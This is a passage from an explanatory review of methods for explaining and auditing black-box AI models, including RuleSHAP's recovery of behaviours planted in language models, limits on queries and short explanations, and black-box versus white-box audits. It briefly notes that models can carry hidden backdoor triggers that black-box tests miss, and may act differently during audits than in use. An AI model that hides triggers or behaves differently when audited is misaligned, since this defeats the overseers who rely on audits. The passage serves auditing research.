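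The researchers then used these words to sort the training images into groups and retrained a classifier to do better on its worst group. Accuracy on that group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% when the true groups were known. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 91.0%. The words were useful for sorting images, but this test needed the training images, which an outside auditor of a black box does not have. It also measured how well the new classifier performs, not how faithfully the words explain the original one.

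UNBOX is slow. Each step took about 15 seconds on two H100 processors, so a class that needed all 1,000 steps would take just over four hours. It can also fail when the target relies on textures that are hard to describe. For "howler monkey", many training images show dense leaves with subtle patterns, and changes to the prompt had little consistent effect on the probability.

### Rules for a language model's behaviour

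When the target is a language model, both its inputs and its outputs are text. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, turns this text into a table. The inputs were requests to explain topics related to climate, health or gender equality. The target rated each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 scales, such as how common, positive or controversial it was. Programs measured the length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity of each answer, and a language model judged three further qualities, such as oversimplification.

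Sovrano then planted behaviours in five language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, by adding an instruction to the prompt whenever a topic met a condition. For example, if a topic was rated 2 or lower for commonness and 3 or higher for positivity, the added instruction was to write several paragraphs. The aim was to recover 14 pairs, each consisting of a condition and the output measure it affected.

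RuleSHAP, Sovrano's method, is an algorithm, so no language model writes the rules. It first calculates which scales matter most, using averaged SHAP values. It then grows many small decision trees that favour those scales, turns their branches into rules and keeps the rules that best predict the output measure. The baselines were a single decision tree and RuleFit, an older method that also extracts rules from many trees but does not use SHAP. The table shows how often the top-ranked rule matched the planted condition exactly, averaged over the five language models:

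| Planted condition | RuleSHAP | RuleFit | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale | 67% | 40% | 0% |
| Two scales together | 72% | 32% | 0% |
| Includes separate ranges, such as a rating of 1, 3 or 5 | 40% | 27% | 0% |
| All 14 pairs | 57% | 31% | 0% |

RuleSHAP's rate ranged from 36% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 79% for GPT-4o. Its lead over RuleFit almost disappeared when Sovrano checked only whether the top rule picked out the same topics as the planted condition, even if the two were written differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. So RuleSHAP was better at stating the exact condition, but RuleFit's rules often covered nearly the same topics.

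Neither method produced a short explanation. RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 rules for each language model, so an auditor would have to rely on the ranking and read only the first few.

Using a table only partly solved the problem of varying one concept at a time. SHAP requires data on what happens when one scale changes and the others stay the same, but nobody can write a topic with exactly those ratings. RuleSHAP therefore substitutes the most similar real topic. This works only with a large collection of topics, and Sovrano used between 4,179 and 10,544 for each language model.

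The experiment was also easier than a real audit because the planted conditions used the same scales that RuleSHAP received, so the right concepts were always in the table. If a language model wrote longer answers whenever a topic involved a particular company, none of the 11 scales would reveal it. Sovrano lists the need for predefined scales as a limitation and suggests using language models to develop and refine them. A language model would then find the concepts, and RuleSHAP would find the rules that connect them.

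## What can queries and short explanations not reveal?

An explainer with every relevant input could still give an incomplete account of the target model, because it can make only a limited number of queries and its explanation must be short enough for a reader to take in. Even complete knowledge of the outputs would not show how the target computes them. An explanation that fits one group of patients also may not fit another.

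### Behaviour the queries never reach

Suppose a sepsis model behaves strangely for a share *p* of patients, and an explainer queries it with patients drawn at random. The chance that *n* queries all miss the strange behaviour is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the behaviour affects one patient in 1,000, the chance of missing it is 37% after 1,000 queries and 5% after 3,000. In general, about 3/*p* queries give a 95% chance of including at least one affected patient.

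An explainer could sample an affected patient and still miss the problem. A sample of 3,000 patients would contain about three affected ones, and the explainer would have to recognise that their outputs were odd and work out what they had in common.

Chosen queries do much better when the behaviour depends on only a few inputs. For example, a model with 25 yes-no inputs might underestimate the risk for patients who meet three particular conditions. Such patients may be rare in a hospital, but if the explainer invents patients by tossing a coin for each input, about one in eight will meet all three. There are 18,400 possible subgroups defined by the values of three inputs, and 100 invented patients have at least a 97% chance of including someone from every subgroup.

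Evenly spaced queries can help in a similar way. Some numerical functions in the FIND benchmark behave abnormally on an interval at least 5 units wide, within a range of 256 units. An explainer that makes 52 evenly spaced queries is certain to hit the interval, while one that makes 52 random queries would miss a 5-unit interval 36% of the time.

Both strategies rely on knowing something about the behaviour in advance, such as the number of conditions or the width of the interval. Without that knowledge, choosing the queries may not help at all. For example, a classifier with 20 yes-no inputs might return "no alert" for all but one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, and the exception could be any of them. Each "no alert" rules out only the combination the explainer tried, so it needs 524,288 queries for an even chance of finding the exception, however it chooses them.

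Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The exception is a black box with so few possible inputs that someone can try them all. They also say that black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

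### Most classifiers have no short description

An explainer that had tried every input might still be unable to describe the results briefly. A classifier with 20 yes-no inputs assigns one of two classes to each of the 1,048,576 input combinations, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible classifiers. Descriptions of *b* bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ of them.

A 500-word text has about 2,800 characters, or roughly 20,000 bits at seven bits per character. Texts of that length can identify only a tiny fraction of the possible classifiers. An exact description of a typical one takes about a million bits, or 27,000 words, which is no shorter than listing its output for every input.

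Accepting some errors doesn't solve the problem. If a description can be wrong on up to 10% of the inputs, it can serve for about 2^492,000 classifiers. Covering all the classifiers would therefore take at least 2^557,000 descriptions, so most classifiers need around 557,000 bits for 90% label agreement. Even 60% agreement, barely better than guessing, takes about 30,000 bits for most classifiers.

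But this argument is about typical classifiers, and trained models are not typical. In a classifier picked at random, one patient's class doesn't help predict the class of another patient who differs in a single input, whereas models trained on patient data usually put similar patients in the same class. In the stroke audit, a formula with only 42 terms matched the models closely.

A small neural network also has a short exact description, namely its weights. One network in Liu and Yang's simulations had 353 weights, which take 11,296 bits at 32 bits each. That is fewer bits than the 500-word text takes, although nobody would understand the network by reading its weights.

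The counting argument therefore shows that no explainer can provide a short, faithful description of every possible black box, but a particular model, such as a hospital's, may still have one.

### A theorem about complete faithfulness

Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a related limit in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. Four conditions cannot all hold: the task is complex, the model does it well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. They require a short explanation because people cannot understand one that is too long to read. The limit matters most for models with long outputs, such as text and images.

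By "completely faithful", they mean that a fixed program could use the explanation to calculate the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone wanted. For any input *x* and output *y*, the theorem states that

−log *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L*|*e*| + 2 log(*L*|*e*| + 1) ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*) + *c*

*Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to *y*. The first term is small when *y* is a good answer and the model performs well. |*e*| is the number of characters in the explanation, and *L* is the largest number of bits that any character takes. *C*(*y*|*x*), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of *y* given *x*, is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. The constant *c* is the same for every model, input and output. The explanation *e* has to cover only the model's behaviour on *x*, and a global explanation must be at least as long, up to a constant.

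The proof uses the explanation as part of a program that produces *y*. Because the explanation gives the probability of every output, a standard coding method can identify *y* with about −log *Q*(*y*|*x*) additional bits. The explanation and these bits are enough to produce *y*, so their combined length cannot be much less than the length of the shortest program that produces it. The logarithm of the explanation's length and the constant account for the extra bits needed to join the parts.

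For example, suppose the shortest program for producing a good answer is 100,000 bits long, and 10,000 bits are enough to identify that answer given the model's probabilities. A completely faithful explanation then needs roughly 90,000 bits, or about 13,000 characters of plain English.

Large language models can be far too large for anyone to read. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading non-stop for a year would get through about 4 billion bits of text. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, which they consider extremely small by 2026 standards, take up 28 billion bits even when compressed to four bits each. The weights and the code that runs the model describe its behaviour completely, but the weights alone would take seven years to read.

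The theorem puts almost no limit on explanations of a sepsis alert or a score from 0 to 100. A tiny program can print any one of these outputs, so *C*(*y*|*x*) is never large, and even a very short explanation satisfies the inequality. The counting argument is more relevant to such models because it covers their outputs for all inputs together.

For text and image generators, the conclusion depends on the premise that no short program does the task well. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, so nobody can check this premise directly. Suzuki and Wang call it a hypothesis and point out that programs could not generate text well until large language models arrived.

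The theorem also covers only completely faithful explanations, so it leaves open whether a short explanation could be nearly right. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. Hospitals would probably lose little by accepting incomplete explanations, since Astra's formulas for the stroke models were also incomplete but matched them closely.

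Suzuki and Wang mention that one way to keep complete faithfulness is to replace the original model with a simple surrogate. The surrogate can then be its own explanation, but it may perform worse than the original.

### The same outputs from different computations

Two models can return the same output for every input and still compute it differently. For example, if every input is 0 or 1, *x*₁ × *x*₂ and min(*x*₁, *x*₂) both equal 1 only when both inputs are 1, so no query can show which of the two calculations a model uses.

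Queries can still reveal some causes. If an explainer changes only a patient's age and the model's score rises, the change in age caused the rise, but the steps between the two remain hidden.

Those steps matter to someone who wants to change the system. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, for example, the language model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the request. The user sees the same refusal either way, but the developer needs to know which part to change. Casper and colleagues list this as a weakness of black-box audits because the auditor cannot study the filter and the model separately.

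They argue for two wider kinds of access. *White-box access* lets an auditor inspect the weights and internal calculations and train the model further. *Outside-the-box access* gives the auditor information about how the developer built and tested the model, including code, training data and documentation.

White-box access makes it easier to search for failures, because the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would affect the output most. It can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a language model that might pander to users' political views. Test conversations can reveal pandering but can't prove that it never happens. If another program could not predict from the model's internal calculations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander.

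Outside-the-box access can answer questions that neither queries nor weights can. For example, documentation might show how a developer defined sepsis and which hospitals supplied the training data, although the new federal rule reduces what US developers must disclose.

Access beyond queries has limits too. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect and that thoroughly analyzing a large model remains an unsolved problem. In the stroke audit, Astra's formulas barely improved when it had access to the weights as well as queries.

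*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Such access provides concrete evidence about the system, works on any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of stronger access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. It also claims that black-box audit results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. At best, this is true of the inputs the auditor tries, and a general description based on those results can still be wrong about other inputs.

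Some decisions depend only on a model's behaviour. A hospital choosing an alert threshold needs to know which patients will trigger an alert. A regulator may want to know whether a model gives different scores to men and women whose other inputs match. Neither needs to know whether the program multiplies two inputs or takes the smaller one.

Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its underlying reasoning is biased. If that bias affects any decisions, some set of inputs would reveal it, so part of the problem is that the tests miss those inputs. But someone who has to repair the model, predict how further training will change it or rule out a hidden trigger needs to know more than how it behaves.

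### When the population changes

A faithfulness score from one hospital may not hold at another, but the difference has a limit if the patients are similar enough. Suppose an explanation gives the wrong label for 2% of patients at one hospital, and no type of patient is more than five times as common at a second hospital. The error there can be at most 10%. In general,

error in the new population ≤ *r* × error in the old population

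where *r* is the largest factor by which any type of patient becomes more common. The error reaches this limit only if all the patients whom the explanation gets wrong become *r* times as common. If the second hospital treats children and the first does not, no finite *r* exists, and the first hospital's score guarantees nothing about the second.

Patients generated by coin toss help find a rare subgroup, but they are a poor sample for estimating how faithful an explanation will be on a hospital ward. Liu and Yang avoided this problem by testing Astra's formulas on real patients.

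A target may also answer unusual queries differently from ordinary ones, so its behaviour in an audit may not match its behaviour in use.

### What queries can guarantee

Queries can come with a mathematical guarantee if the task is narrow enough. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for a small set of features, *K*, that largely settles a classifier's output. They measure how well a set does this with

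error(*K*) = probability that two random inputs with the same values for the features in *K* get different labels

If a lender's model nearly always gives applicants with the same income the same decision, income alone has a low error. If the decision also depends on debt, adding the debt-to-income ratio lowers the error further. An error of 0 means the features completely determine the label, while 0.5 means they predict it no better than a coin toss.

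The user chooses the maximum number of features, *k*, a tolerance, ε, and an acceptable chance of failure, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds a set that satisfies

error(*K*) ≤ lowest error of any set with at most *k* features + ε

The guarantee requires a two-class classifier whose features each have a limited number of values. The features must be independent, every value must have a nonzero probability, and the algorithm must be able to query any combination of values.

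The method relies on the fact that any such classifier can be written as a weighted sum of products. For yes-no features, write "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, and suppose that both are equally common. A classifier that raises an alert when a patient has either of two symptoms is then

*f* = ½ + ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ − ½*x*₁*x*₂

which equals 1 for an alert and −1 for no alert. The squares of the weights always add up to 1, and they also give the error of every set of features:

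error(*K*) = ½ × (1 − sum of squared weights on terms that use only features in *K*)

For the first symptom alone, the relevant terms are the constant and ½*x*₁, so the error is ½ × (1 − ¼ − ¼) = ¼. This is correct because patients with the first symptom always trigger an alert, and those without it do so half the time. Adding the second symptom reduces the error to 0.

The algorithm therefore has to find the terms with large weights. With 20 yes-no features there are more than a million possible terms, so it estimates the total squared weight of groups of terms, discards the groups with little weight and splits the rest into smaller groups. It needs query access because it makes these estimates by comparing the target's outputs for pairs of inputs that share some values but not others.

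In one artificial test, the target always returned the same class when one particular feature was 1. Otherwise, its answer depended on whether an odd or even number of features in a hidden group were 1. A greedy method, which adds whichever feature helps most at each step, usually picked only that one feature, because no member of the hidden group helped on its own. Its error was ¼ in 28 of the 30 runs with at least three relevant features. Koriche and Bounia's algorithm found all the relevant features in all 40 of its runs.

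They also tested neural networks trained on nine real datasets, after turning every feature into a yes-no question. Their algorithm found the best possible set of features in 246 of 270 runs, and the greedy method found it in 211. The best sets of five features had errors between about 0.05 and 0.25. For a random classifier with 20 inputs, no set of five features would have an error far below 0.5. This is further evidence that trained models are much more regular than random functions, although some of the networks may have scored well partly because they returned one class most of the time.

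The algorithm performed much better than its guarantee. Koriche and Bounia set ε to 0.35, which is large for an error that cannot exceed 0.5. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending, the best three features had an error of 0.138, so the guarantee allowed an error of up to 0.488, which is almost useless. The algorithm still found the best set every time, using only a hundredth of the samples that the theorem requires.

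Even with that reduction, the algorithm made about 35 billion queries to find five features out of 20, although only 1,048,576 different inputs exist. Querying each input once would have given an exact answer with about 33,000 times fewer queries.

Each extra yes-no feature doubles the number of possible inputs but adds relatively few queries to the algorithm. With the same settings and about 36 features or more, the algorithm would therefore need fewer queries than trying every input. But Koriche and Bounia report that runs with around 60 features took several hours. They also report that the guarantee then held only trivially, because ε was larger than any improvement a small set of features could offer over using none.

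The algorithm also returns only the names of the features, not their effects. For COMPAS, the three features were whether a person was over 31, whether they had more than two prior offences and whether they were under 25. To predict the network's labels, someone would still have to find the most common label for each of the eight combinations of answers.

The error of 0.138 limits how faithful that table would be. If a share *m* of the inputs with one combination get the less common label, two of them chosen at random get different labels with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*), which is between *m* and 2*m*. The table's labels would therefore be wrong for 6.9% to 13.8% of inputs, a label agreement of 86% to 93%.

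But two of the eight combinations describe people who are over 31 and under 25. The method includes them because it treats the features as independent, and they count towards the error of 0.138, so the label agreement for real defendants could be higher or lower. Koriche and Bounia say the independence assumption does not capture the dependencies in real data, and leave extending the method to future work.

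A set of features can also meet the guarantee and miss rare behaviour. An exception that affects one input in 1,000 changes the error by at most about 0.002, so a set can be close to the best possible and still omit the feature that triggers the exception.
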